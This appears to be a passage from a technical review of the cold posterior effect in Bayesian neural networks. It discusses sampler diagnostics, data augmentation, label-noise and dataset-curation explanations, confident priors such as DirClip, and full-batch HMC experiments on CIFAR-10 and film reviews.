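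$$\text{DC}\Big(\tfrac{p_1+p_2}{2}\Big)=\tfrac12\,\text{DC}(p_1)+\tfrac12\,\text{DC}(p_2)-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big]$$

The last term, 0.058 in the example, measures disagreement and always lowers the result. Averaging helps if the networks are overconfident and hurts if they are already calibrated or underconfident.

If the model and prior are right, the posterior predictive at T = 1 is calibrated on average. The same identity then implies that the individual networks are overconfident by just enough to offset their disagreement. If they disagree more than that, the average is underconfident. Cooling reduces the disagreement by restricting the average to fewer, more similar networks.

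Experiments with other kinds of averaging show the same thing. Rahaman and Thiery tested SWAG and MC-dropout, two approximations to Bayesian averaging that need little compute, on networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Mixup tends to make networks underconfident even before averaging. On CIFAR-100, averaging twenty models raised the ECE from 3.34% to 5.49% with SWAG and from 4.92% to 9.05% with MC-dropout. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also found, both theoretically and experimentally, that an ensemble of calibrated models is miscalibrated. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports the same problem in ensembles that forecast the El Niño climate cycle. These ensembles had a worse ECE than almost all their members until temperature scaling corrected it.

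Underconfidence at T = 1 is a plausible reason for the better ECE that Wenzel and colleagues found, but the improvement alone does not prove it, because ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Underconfidence cannot explain the lower accuracy at T = 1, where the averaged prediction ranked a wrong class first more often, because adjusting confidence does not change which class ranks first.

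### Is the sampler at fault?

We can't learn anything about Bayes' rule from poor predictions at T = 1 if the sampler doesn't produce the intended posterior. Wenzel and colleagues tested four ways the sampler might be failing to do so.

Wenzel and colleagues concluded that they could rule out inaccurate simulation as the cause of the effect "with reasonably high confidence". In a correct simulation, the average squared momentum of each group of weights, suitably scaled, should be close to T. This quantity is called the kinetic temperature, and its distribution is known, so they could count how many groups fell outside a 99% interval. For the ResNet, 2 of 132 did, about as many as expected by chance. Without cyclical steps or preconditioning, 51 did. The review classifier needed both corrections, reaching 81.95% accuracy with them and 50%, no better than guessing, with neither.

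These diagnostics show whether the sampler moves correctly in the regions it visits, but they can miss regions it never reaches. They are also weak evidence of predictive quality. The ResNet scored 88.49% with cyclical steps but no preconditioning, slightly higher than with both.

**No accept-reject step.** Exact samplers such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) check each proposed move and reject some, which removes the bias that finite steps cause. This takes too much computation for large networks, so Wenzel and colleagues compared HMC with their own sampler, which skips the check, on tiny networks with one to three layers of ten units. They drew a network at random from a prior and used it to label 100 training points, so in theory T = 1 should be best. Both samplers did best at T = 1, and their predictions nearly matched, so the missing step caused no cold posterior effect in this case.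 In his reading notes on the paper, Matt Graham questions whether the result carries over to realistic networks and data.

**Minibatch noise.** Estimating the gradient from a small batch adds noise, which could raise the simulation's temperature above its nominal value. If so, larger batches should weaken the effect. But T below 1 remained best for the ResNet at every batch size from 32 to 256, and for the review classifier at every size tested. The smallest batches, which are the noisiest, even had the best NLL. The paper concluded that minibatch noise alone could not explain the effect.

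**Too few samples.** Networks drawn at T = 1 differ more from one another than networks drawn at a low temperature, so 27 of them may give a poor estimate of the full average. Statistical theory predicts how the expected NLL changes with the number of models S:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(S)]=C(\infty)+\frac{a_1}{S}+\frac{a_2}{S^2}+\dots$$

Wenzel and colleagues fitted this curve to ensembles of 20 or more members and estimated that an infinite ensemble at T = 1 would have an NLL of 0.341, compared with 0.358 for the actual ensemble. More sampling would therefore help a little, but not enough to match the cold posteriors. This rules out too few samples as the explanation, provided that the sampler would eventually explore the whole posterior.

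They also tested whether the sampler destroys some benefit of ordinary training. SGD starts from carefully scaled random weights, and its path from there may favour solutions that generalise well. They trained a ResNet with SGD, ran the sampler for 500 epochs and then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy and NLL, so sampling had not done lasting damage.

These results all come from one type of sampler. Cheng and colleagues compared seven less computationally demanding approximations on three image datasets, without data augmentation, and found that the size of the effect depended heavily on the method. Cooling helped variational methods that treat every weight as independent a great deal, but made little difference to ensembles whose members repel one another in weight space. Replacing the Gaussian prior with three other simple priors barely changed the results.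 Apparently, a crude approximation can itself cause a cold posterior effect, even if the 2020 sampler did not.

### A likelihood altered by training tricks

The remaining possible cause was the model. Image classifiers rely on techniques that do not fit the definition of a likelihood, so the likelihood could be at fault, although this seemed unlikely at first because SGD does well with the same one. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on which other images are in the batch. Wenzel and colleagues call the result a "dirty" likelihood.

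Data augmentation has a subtler effect, which is to penalise networks that make different predictions for altered copies of the same image. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for a photograph and 0.2 for its mirror image. If the orientation is random, the probability of the label is the average, 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. Training instead averages the two logarithms, which gives −0.92. The average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, and the gap grows with the difference between the two predictions. Wenzel and colleagues showed that this penalty can be expressed as a change of prior, though they concede that the result is "in a sense" vacuous, since a suitable prior can produce any posterior. Their analysis also implies that augmentation is no reason to count the data more than once, which weakens the case for the factors of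 five and ten in some of the earlier papers.

To test the explanation, they trained a ResNet-20 without augmentation and with a different form of normalisation that does not depend on the batch:

| Clean ResNet-20 | Accuracy | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 87.1% ± 0.13 | 0.3918 ± 0.0021 |
| T = 0.0193 | 87.8% ± 0.16 | 0.393 ± 0.015 |

Cooling still raised accuracy, but only by 0.7 percentage points, and it did not improve NLL. Wenzel and colleagues called this result "slightly inconclusive" but judged that dirty likelihoods were probably not the cause, mainly because the review classifier had a clean likelihood from the start and still performed best when cooled.

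That argument is fair for the reviews but applies less to the images. Most of the effect on images disappeared when the training tricks were removed, and *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* later concluded that augmentation was largely responsible for it. Wenzel and colleagues also rejected Wilson and Izmailov's proposal that cooling is simply Bayes' rule with a different likelihood, which began a separate dispute.

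### A prior that expects one answer for every image

A standard normal prior treats all the weights alike, but it can still favour some functions over others. Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from this prior and ran each on the CIFAR-10 training set. A typical network assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes. These classes differed between draws, so the average over 100 draws was close to uniform.

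Changing the prior's variance did not help. The best temperature was well below 1 at every variance tested, from 0.001 to 10. A common rule that scales each layer's weights by its number of inputs left the draws just as lopsided. It also lowered overall performance and did not remove the cold posterior effect.

The variance test is also evidence about how cooling works, because cooling a Gaussian prior shrinks its variance. In notes on the experiments, Graham objects that they never cooled the likelihood and the prior separately, and suggests that the main effect comes from the prior. If shrinking the prior were all that mattered, a small enough variance at T = 1 should have done as well as a cold posterior. It did not, which suggests that the extra weight on the data matters too, though cooling the two separately would have been a better, more direct test.

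Two further experiments varied how much the prior could matter. The prior enters U once, while every example adds its own term, so a bad prior should do the most harm when data are scarce. Wenzel and colleagues shrank the training sets and compared the T = 1 posterior with SGD on the same energy U. On reviews, the Bayesian predictions deteriorated quickly, as expected if the prior is bad. On images, they held up well, while SGD's performance deteriorated. Wenzel and colleagues considered these results inconclusive but wrote that they "somewhat implicate" the prior. In the other experiment, simple fully connected networks needed lower temperatures as they became deeper or wider. This is consistent with a poor prior doing more harm in larger networks, but there could be other explanations.

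The prior was thus the main suspected cause left, but Wenzel and colleagues did not claim to have found the cause. They said there might be others, and they had no simple fix for the prior. They also cited Masegosa, who derives alternatives to the Bayes posterior from a tighter PAC-Bayes bound. These alternatives favor disagreement among the networks and can predict better when the model is wrong. Cooling normally reduces disagreement, so it is unlikely to be the only way to improve on T = 1.

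### A reaction from statisticians

In February 2020, soon after the paper appeared, Yuling Yao discussed it in a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog called *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* Yao doubted that the sampler had reached the posterior at all, and thought the obvious test was to start several independent runs and see whether they converged on the same distribution. Yao also saw a clear discrepancy between the two samplers in the small HMC comparison, where Wenzel and colleagues saw close agreement. Yao argued that HMC itself would probably fail to explore the posterior of a network as complicated as a ResNet.

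The post's other argument would hold even with a perfect sampler. Yao had simulated data from an ordinary linear regression, with 100 observations, 20 coefficients and a correctly specified model. On average over many repetitions, a variational approximation predicted new data better than the exact posterior did. The approximation was too narrow, so it behaved somewhat like a cold posterior. Bayes' rule is optimal only on average over parameters drawn from the prior, so for one particular set of coefficients, a narrower distribution can predict better by acting as extra regularisation. Yao preferred to use a more informative prior instead, which is easier to interpret than a tuned temperature.

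Yao also raised the possibility that these architectures, and tricks such as dropout, might not suit an average over the posterior, because researchers had designed and tuned them to make a single trained network predict well. The experiments had not tested this.

Gelman added a postscript agreeing that the full posterior would be the best choice if the model were correct, but pointing out that no model is. He wrote that the single most probable setting makes more sense than the full posterior in some problems, and he had no good rule for when. The first reader to comment blamed the prior, writing that one fixed scale for every layer already works badly in a network with a single hidden layer. The commenter wanted to see tests of hierarchical priors, which learn the scales from the data and which Radford Neal and David MacKay had worked on in the 1990s.

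## 2020 to 2024: models that expect more label noise than the data contain

Wenzel and colleagues mainly suspected the prior over weights. Other researchers argued that the standard Bayesian classifier treats labels as noisier than they are, and that cooling corrects this. In regression, the modeller chooses a variance for the measurement noise. The softmax likelihood has no such setting, so researchers use the same classifier whether or not anyone has checked the labels. The classifier should bend its boundary around every point if all the labels are right, but should draw a simpler boundary and treat a few stray points as errors if some are wrong. Cheng and colleagues still listed a wrong likelihood among the prominent explanations in 2026, though their experiments did not test it.

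### Two labels for one input

*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) measures how much label noise a model assumes by using the model's probability that a second person would label an already labelled training image differently. For a carefully checked dataset, this probability should be close to zero. In the paper's two-class example, which had a very broad prior on the logits, it was 2% at T = 1 and about 0.4% at T = 0.01.

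They also found the cold posterior effect in a Gaussian process, the one that a network with two hidden layers approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. Its posterior is over the function's values at the inputs instead of the weights, and it has a single peak, so a sampler is less likely to miss part of it. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, temperatures below 1 still improved both accuracy and log-likelihood on 10,000 test images. The difficulty of exploring a network's weights therefore cannot be the only cause of the effect. However, the result does not show that label noise is the cause, because the Gaussian process's prior could also have been poor in other respects.

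Regression allows a cleaner test because the posterior has an exact formula. Adlam and colleagues drew a random function, recorded 100 points from it and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They gave the model the correct prior over functions but varied the noise standard deviation it assumed. When it assumed the correct value, T = 1 predicted best. When it assumed 1, the best temperature was below 1, and when it assumed 0.01, the best temperature was above 1. Cooling this model multiplies both the prior variance of the function and the noise variance by T, so a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model that assumes less noise. Overestimating the noise is enough to produce a cold posterior effect, although classification has no equally exact relationship between temperature and noise.

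If the labels contain no noise, every function in the posterior should fit every training label. Adlam and colleagues note that ensembles of ordinary networks often meet this condition and that standard Bayesian networks do not. They suggest this is one reason such ensembles often give better uncertainty estimates on clean datasets.

### Images that survive a vote

Aitchison attributed the clean labels in benchmark datasets to the way the datasets were curated. The creators of ImageNet included an image only if several labellers agreed on it. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 had instructions to leave out doubtful images, and the dataset's creator then checked every label.

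Aitchison models this curation as a vote. Draw an image x and ask S people to label it independently. Each gives label y with probability p(y | x, θ), and anyone who finds the image ambiguous picks a label at random. Keep the image only if all S people agree. The probability of a unanimous y is then

$$P(Y=y\mid x,\theta)=\prod_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta)=p(y\mid x,\theta)^{S}$$

This is the tempered likelihood with T = 1/S. For example, suppose three people label an image independently, and each says "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1. The image enters the dataset as a cat with probability 0.729 and as a dog with probability 0.001. Otherwise, with probability 0.27, the labels disagree and the image is discarded. If each person were equally likely to choose either label, the chance of discarding the image would be 75%. An image's presence in the dataset therefore suggests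 that it is not close to the boundary between classes.

If the curators had saved the discarded images, each one would add a factor to the likelihood, namely the probability of disagreement:

$$P(\text{discard}\mid x,\theta)=1-\sum_{k}p(k\mid x,\theta)^{S}$$

Usually nobody knows what these images looked like. It is tempting to ignore them and use the probability of the label given that the image survived, which is p(y | x, θ)^S divided by its sum over classes. Aitchison shows that this is wrong, because it ignores the evidence in which images survived. The correct likelihood treats the image as random too. The probability of drawing x and then getting a unanimous y is

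$$P(x)\,p(y\mid x,\theta)^{S}$$

Since P(x) does not depend on the weights, it drops out, leaving the same power as before with no division. An unknown discarded image contributes the probability of disagreement averaged over all the images it could have been:

$$\int P(x)\Big(1-\sum_{k}p(k\mid x,\theta)^{S}\Big)dx$$

Computing this factor requires the distribution of all candidate images, which researchers do not have. Cold posteriors leave the factor out. It would have favoured networks that make uncertain predictions on some images, so omitting it shifts the posterior further towards confident networks.

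A second mismatch arises because the test images usually passed the same vote. Predictions for them should therefore use the normalised power, but standard practice uses the probability for a single labeller. Because of both mismatches, T = 1/S holds only approximately. Aitchison confirmed this on artificial data. With the full likelihood, which includes the discarded inputs, T = 1 was best. With standard practice, the best temperature fell roughly in line with 1/S as S rose. But when Aitchison trained in the standard way and included the discarded inputs in the test, the best temperature returned to about 1. The benefit of cooling in this model depends partly on testing only on inputs that people agree about.

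Three experiments on real images tested the theory:

- **Galaxies.** Galaxy Zoo 2 is a collection of galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. Aitchison compared 12,500 random galaxies with the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, keeping the mix of classes the same. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set and by only about 20% on the random one.
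- **Many labels per image.** CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Aitchison trained on these images and tested on the original training set. With one label per image, cooling helped a great deal. With all 50, it made little difference.
- **Wrong labels.** Replacing some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones weakened the cold posterior effect, and enough noise reversed it, so that temperatures close to 1 did better.

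The third result is the hardest to explain by a bad prior over weights, since label noise should not make a bad prior better. The second result is less informative because any theory in which the likelihood is too weak predicts it. Fifty labels make the likelihood about fifty times stronger, much as tempering at T = 1/50 does. Aitchison acknowledges the similarity and replies that a Bayesian should condition on all the labels anyway. The galaxies with high agreement were also much easier to classify, which makes it harder to separate the effect of curation from that of easy images.

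The size of the effect is also hard to explain with this theory. Later work found a best temperature of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, which would correspond to a unanimous vote of a thousand people. Aitchison did not claim that curation was the only cause, and warned that needing very strong tempering may be a sign of faulty inference or a bad prior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* later found no cold posterior effect on the same curated images when data augmentation was turned off, which is also hard to reconcile with curation as the main cause.

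### How confident one label makes a classifier

A short calculation by Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, shows how weak the evidence from a single label can be. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Write f₁, …, f_K for the probabilities a network gives to the K classes on one training image. The Dirichlet density and its mean are

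$$\text{Dir}(f)\;\propto\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}f_k^{\,a_k-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[f_k]=\frac{a_k}{a_1+\dots+a_K}$$

The numbers a_k, called concentrations, behave like counts of past observations. If they all equal 1, the distribution makes every list of probabilities equally likely.

If the image has label y, the softmax likelihood multiplies the density by f_y, which raises a_y from 1 to 2. In CIFAR-100, the other 99 concentrations stay at 1, so the expected probability of label y after observing it is 2/(99 + 2) = 2/101, or about 2%.

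There are two ways to raise it. One is tempering, which multiplies the density by f_y^(1/T) instead of f_y and so adds 1/T to the count. The other is to start with smaller concentrations, so that one observation outweighs them.

| | Starting concentration | Added by the label | Expected probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1 | 1 | 2/101 ≈ 2% |
| Tempered, T = 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 101/200 = 50.5% |
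| Concentration 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01/2 = 101/200 = 50.5% |

The last two rows agree only in their averages. In the tempered model, the probability of the label nearly always lies between 43% and 58%. With a concentration of 0.01, it is spread almost evenly between 0 and 100%, because small concentrations favour confidence in some class, whether or not it is the right one.

The calculation treats each image separately and assumes a flat prior over its class probabilities. In a real network, all images share the same weights, so evidence from one affects the predictions for the others. The same arithmetic gives 2/11, or 18%, for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, yet Wenzel and colleagues' network classified 88.2% of test images correctly at T = 1. The calculation shows why a standard classifier might be underconfident about its training labels, but not by how much.

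Kapoor and colleagues made the second remedy practical with the noisy Dirichlet model, which adapts an earlier idea from Gaussian processes. The model keeps the softmax likelihood and multiplies the prior over weights by a Dirichlet density with a small concentration for every training image. The new prior depends on the training images but not on their labels, and it favours confident predictions on those images but allows uncertain ones elsewhere. Sampling directly from this model was numerically unstable, so for the experiments Kapoor and colleagues approximated the Dirichlet prior and the likelihood together by a Gaussian over each logit.

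They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation. The standard likelihood gave the best accuracy at T = 0.001. The noisy Dirichlet model, with a concentration of 0.000001, had roughly the same accuracy at every temperature and was close to the best result at T = 1. They also replaced varying shares of the labels in CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. At every noise level, a tuned temperature or concentration beat the standard model, and the best setting changed with the amount of noise. On Tiny ImageNet with heavy noise, the noisy Dirichlet model clearly beat tempering. They tried temperatures up to 10, so the advantage on noisy labels may not have come from cooling.

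These results support the view that a classifier needs some setting for label noise. They do not show that clean labels are the main reason for cooling, because Kapoor and colleagues also argue that data augmentation makes the likelihood too weak, and that this explains most cold posterior effects in the literature.

### The argument over validity

Wilson and Izmailov say that cooling to correct a wrong assumption about noise is in keeping with Bayesian principles, and Kapoor and colleagues share this position. They argue that every model of a complex dataset is wrong in some way, so it would be surprising if exactly T = 1 turned out best, and someone who knows this should use the temperature to express that belief rather than insist on 1.

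They also made the more specific claim that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model whose likelihood is p^(1/T). Wenzel and colleagues replied that the new likelihood no longer sums to one over the classes. At T = 1/3, class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.729 and 0.001, which add up to 0.73. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.125 each, which add up to 0.25. Since the total depends on the weights, dividing by it changes the posterior. In regression with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the total is the same for all weights and the claim holds, so Adlam and colleagues could treat cooling there as a change of model.

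Normalising the powered likelihood makes a large difference. For a coin with a flat prior and a single toss that lands heads, the ordinary posterior gives heads an average probability of 67%. Tempering at T = 0.1 raises this to 92%. With normalisation, no temperature can raise it above 75%, because at low temperatures the likelihood becomes flat for all coins that favour heads. Kapoor and colleagues, who use a similar example, found that normalising did not remove the cold posterior effect in ResNet-18.

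Wenzel and colleagues made the unnormalised version sum to one by adding an extra class that absorbs the missing probability, 0.27 in the first case above and 0.75 in the second. They rejected this as "entirely non-Bayesian" because the modeller knows that the extra class can never occur. Under Aitchison's voting scheme, the extra class represents someone discarding the image, because its probability has the same formula as the probability that three labellers disagree. That outcome does occur, although the published dataset doesn't record it. This only partly answers the objection, because a complete model would also have to include the factor for the discarded images.

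Kapoor and colleagues offer another reading, in which each training label counts as 1/T observations of the same class. They call this "uncontroversial and perfectly valid", but it is the same operation that Wenzel and colleagues criticised as overcounting the data. Whether it is reasonable depends on whether many more people labelling the same image would choose the same class. In CIFAR-10H, all 50 or so labellers agreed on almost half the images, so counting one label as fifty would be roughly right for those images but would overstate the agreement on the rest.

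Kapoor and colleagues also point out that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, so proving validity does not show which model predicts best. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* gives the strongest defence of cooling. It considers underfitting the general condition behind the cold posterior effect and calls cold posteriors a fully Bayesian remedy. But the prior in its rewritten model is derived afterwards from the algebra rather than chosen beforehand.

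### Writing the confidence into the prior

Marek, Paige and Izmailov instead left the likelihood unchanged and tried to match a cold posterior with a confident prior, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 (*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, 2024).

The most obvious way to make the posterior more confident, increasing the variance of a Gaussian prior over weights, fails at T = 1. A larger variance makes the logits larger, so networks drawn from the prior become more confident. But when Marek and colleagues tested 15 prior scales at 16 temperatures each, the trained networks had low confidence at T = 1 at every scale, even when draws from the prior were highly confident. At low temperatures, a prior with confidence near 10%, the minimum for ten classes, could lead to a posterior with 99% confidence. A prior can favour confident networks in general without favouring those that fit the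 training labels confidently.

A Dirichlet prior can act directly on the training predictions, but the plain version leaves no valid distribution over the weights to sample when its concentration is below 1. Its density then becomes infinite as the probability of any class approaches zero. The integral over probabilities is still finite, but weights have no upper limit. Marek and colleagues fixed all the weights of a trained network except one bias in the output layer. As this bias goes to infinity, the other classes' probabilities approach zero and the density grows without limit, so its integral over the weights is infinite. This explains the instability that Kapoor and colleagues encountered.

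The Gaussian approximation avoids this problem, but Marek and colleagues showed that it changes the likelihood as well as the prior. They separated it into a valid prior and a likelihood with a squared term in the log-probability of the true class. Together, these matched the test accuracy of a cold posterior, but neither did so alone. The success of the noisy Dirichlet experiments is therefore not evidence that a new prior is enough.

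#### DirClip

Marek and colleagues' own solution, DirClip, stops the density from growing once a log-probability falls below a cut-off v, such as −10 or −50:

$$\log p(f)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a-1)\max(\log f_k,\,v)+\text{constant}$$

The density now has an upper limit, so combining it with a Gaussian prior on the weights gives a valid distribution. Without tempering, lowering the concentration a from 1 raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to the cold posterior's.

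From random starting weights, training collapsed to 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, once the concentration a fell below 0.8. The prior pulls each prediction towards the nearest class, and if that pull is stronger than the likelihood's, wrong predictions become more and more confident. Marek and colleagues derived a threshold of about (K − 2)/K for K classes, which is 0.8 for ten classes and would be 0.98 for a hundred. For lower concentrations, they therefore started from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

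DirClip's test log-likelihood fell as its accuracy rose, whereas cooling improved both. Individual DirClip networks gave the true class a log-probability below −10 on almost 10% of test images, which networks from the cold posterior never did. Averaging fixes this if at least one network in the ensemble gives the true class a reasonable probability, but DirClip needed about 200 networks to reach a likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20. Marek and colleagues therefore attribute the poor likelihood to the small ensembles, usually eight networks, and not to the DirClip posterior itself. With only eight networks, DirClip's probabilities are still much worse than the cold posterior's.

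#### The confidence prior

The trouble comes from what a Dirichlet density rewards. With three classes and a concentration of 0.01, DirClip gives a density of about 3.6 to the prediction 99%, 0.5%, 0.5%. It gives about 1,102 to a prediction that splits almost evenly between two classes and leaves 0.00002% for the third. The prior favours tiny probabilities, which are not the same as confidence. Marek and colleagues therefore designed a second prior that depends only on the largest probability:

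$$p(f)\;\propto\;\big(\max_k f_k\big)^{1/T-1}$$

If the true class y has the largest probability, multiplying the confidence prior by the ordinary likelihood f_y gives f_y^(1/T), which is the cooled likelihood. The two differ when the network is wrong. For example, if the network gives 90% to a wrong class and 10% to the right one at T = 0.1, the cooled likelihood is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, while the confidence prior times the ordinary likelihood is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.04. Marek and colleagues prove that the two approach the same distribution as T goes to zero, which supports reading a very cold posterior as an approximation to a valid Bayesian model.

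Nobody has a practical way to sample that model's posterior, which has many local peaks where the network is confident in a wrong class. In one example at a very low temperature, these peaks hold less than 0.0001% of the probability, but a sampler that moves in small steps could get stuck there up to half the time. So there is no test accuracy to compare with the cold posterior's.

Marek and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not require tempering, but that cold posteriors remain the practical choice because they are much easier to sample. They could not try other datasets or networks because their ResNet-20 experiments took about 30 million epochs of training. They also left data augmentation on when comparing the priors, so the augmentation, rather than the standard model's assumptions about label noise, may have caused most of the low confidence they set out to correct.

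## 2021 and 2022: exact sampling, data augmentation and priors

The suspicion that data augmentation causes most of the cold posterior effect dates from 2021. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues returned to Wenzel and colleagues' two test cases, classifying images and film reviews, and sampled the posteriors far more accurately. They found that networks trained without augmentation predicted well at T = 1. Other groups then tried to work out what augmentation does to a posterior, and whether the effect can occur without it.

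### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the whole training set

Wenzel and colleagues' sampler estimated each gradient from a small batch and accepted every move. Full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does neither. One iteration works like this:

1. Give the weights a fresh random momentum m.
2. Let them roll over the energy landscape U without friction, in many small steps. Each step needs the gradient on the entire training set.
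3. Compare the total energy H = U(θ) + |m|²/2 at the start and the end. A perfect simulation would leave H unchanged, so any change is an error caused by the step size. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), and otherwise keep the old ones.

Each HMC trajectory must be long enough for the new sample to differ from the last one. Izmailov and colleagues chose a length of πs/2, where s is the standard deviation of the prior, because this gives an independent sample when the distribution is purely Gaussian. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each trajectory takes 70,248 steps. They ran three independent chains of 290 iterations on CIFAR-10 and discarded the first 50 of each, which left 720 sampled networks. This required more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for one of their SGD networks. Each sample took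 about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They describe HMC as a measuring instrument and do not recommend it for practical use.

At T = 1 and without augmentation, HMC reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.4% for a single SGD network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50. HMC also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on the film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues varied the temperature on the reviews from 0.03 to 10, using one chain of 40 samples per temperature, but reported no similar HMC comparison on CIFAR-10. Accuracy and log-likelihood on the reviews were best at T = 1, while ECE was slightly better at colder temperatures.

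On CIFAR-10, the averaged prediction at T = 1 was somewhat underconfident, although many of the sampled networks were overconfident. For some test images, the probability of the true class varied between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one sampled network to the next. Averaging such networks makes the prediction less confident, as Rahaman and Thiery's identity implies.

The three HMC chains also provide the convergence test that Yao had asked for. Their predictions nearly matched, but their weights did not. The standard diagnostic R̂ compares the variation across all the chains with the variation inside each, and is near 1 when the two match. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the reviews, but very large for some individual weights. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule out that most of the posterior lies in a region the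 sampler never finds.

### Four networks with and without augmentation

The HMC experiments differ from the 2020 experiments in several ways, so HMC's success at T = 1 does not show what caused the original effect. Izmailov and colleagues therefore used Wenzel and colleagues' code and changed only the augmentation and the type of normalisation in the ResNet-20 experiment. Wenzel and colleagues had used filter response normalisation, which does not depend on the batch, in their clean ResNet-20.

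| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped both networks trained with augmentation and harmed both trained without it, regardless of normalisation. With batch normalisation, augmentation raised accuracy by only half a percentage point at T = 1, but by almost six points at T = 0.1. The best result requires both augmentation and cooling, so switching augmentation off to remove the cold posterior effect means accepting lower accuracy.

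The effect on film reviews is harder to explain, because Wenzel and colleagues had found it there without augmentation. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings, the review classifier reached 85.5% at T = 1, compared with 81.95% in the original paper. They did not identify why the results differed. The difference matters because the review classifier was Wenzel and colleagues' main evidence that training tricks did not cause the effect.

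### How averaging over copies weakens a label

In ordinary training, the sampler draws one randomly altered copy of each image per epoch. Kapoor and colleagues worked out what distribution this produces in the long run. If an image x has K possible copies t₁(x), …, t_K(x), the random draws average the log-likelihood over all of them, and the sampler's target becomes

$$p_{\text{aug}}(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p\big(y_i\mid t_k(x_i),\theta\big)^{1/K}$$

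Raising each copy's likelihood to the power 1/K makes the K copies of an image count together as one example. Relative to a posterior that counts all nK images as separate examples, this is a warm posterior with T = K.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has four versions, the original and three alterations. Network A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on every version, and network B gives it 0.6. The photograph's contribution to the likelihood depends on how one counts the versions:

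| Treatment of the four versions | Factor for A | Factor for B | Odds in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged loss, power 1/4 each | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Averaged loss cooled to T = 1/2 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 2.25 |
| Four independent examples, power 1 each | 0.656 | 0.130 | 5.06 |

The averaged loss looks reasonable here because the single label counts once. It causes a problem when the networks differ on only one version of the photograph. Suppose A gives the label a probability of 0.9 on the original and B gives it 0.6, but both give it 0.8 on each of the three altered copies. Training on the original alone would favour A by 1.5 to 1. With the averaged loss, the odds fall to 1.5^(1/4), or about 1.11 to 1, so adding the copies has made the label weaker evidence about the photograph that a person labelled.

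Kapoor and colleagues demonstrate this with a Gaussian process whose altered inputs lie so far from the originals that fitting one does not affect the other. As they raised K from 1 to 10, the fit to the original points became steadily vaguer. In this extreme case, cooling to T = 1/K corrects the problem exactly. Real copies fall between this case and the opposite extreme, where all the copies are identical and the same cooling would be quite wrong because it would count one label K times.

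If this account is right, more varied augmentation should call for colder posteriors. Kapoor and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Augmentation | Approximate K | Best T by test NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical flips | 2 | 1 |
| Crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, a very diverse set of alterations | much larger | 0.0001 or lower |

Augmentation also worsened the fit to the unaltered training images over a wide range of temperatures. The best temperature moves with the amount of augmentation in the predicted direction, which is stronger evidence than the four-network comparison. Kapoor and colleagues derived a likelihood that accounts for the dependence between copies, but it was much harder to sample from and brought no significant benefit over simple tempering.

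### What a set of copies is worth

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, treat altered copies of a training example like repeated blood-pressure readings from one patient. Ten readings give more information than one, but less than single readings from ten patients.

They can calculate the value exactly in a simple case. Someone wants to estimate a mean from measurements with variance σ², and makes B copies of each measurement by adding random noise with variance s². All copies of one measurement share its original error, so they are correlated. If the analyst wrongly treats them as independent, tempering the likelihood at

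$$T^*=\frac{s^2+B\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

gives exactly the posterior that a correct treatment of the correlation would have given. With ten copies and s² = σ², T* is 5.5, so ten copies are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. When the added noise is tiny, T* approaches 10 and the copies are worth only one.

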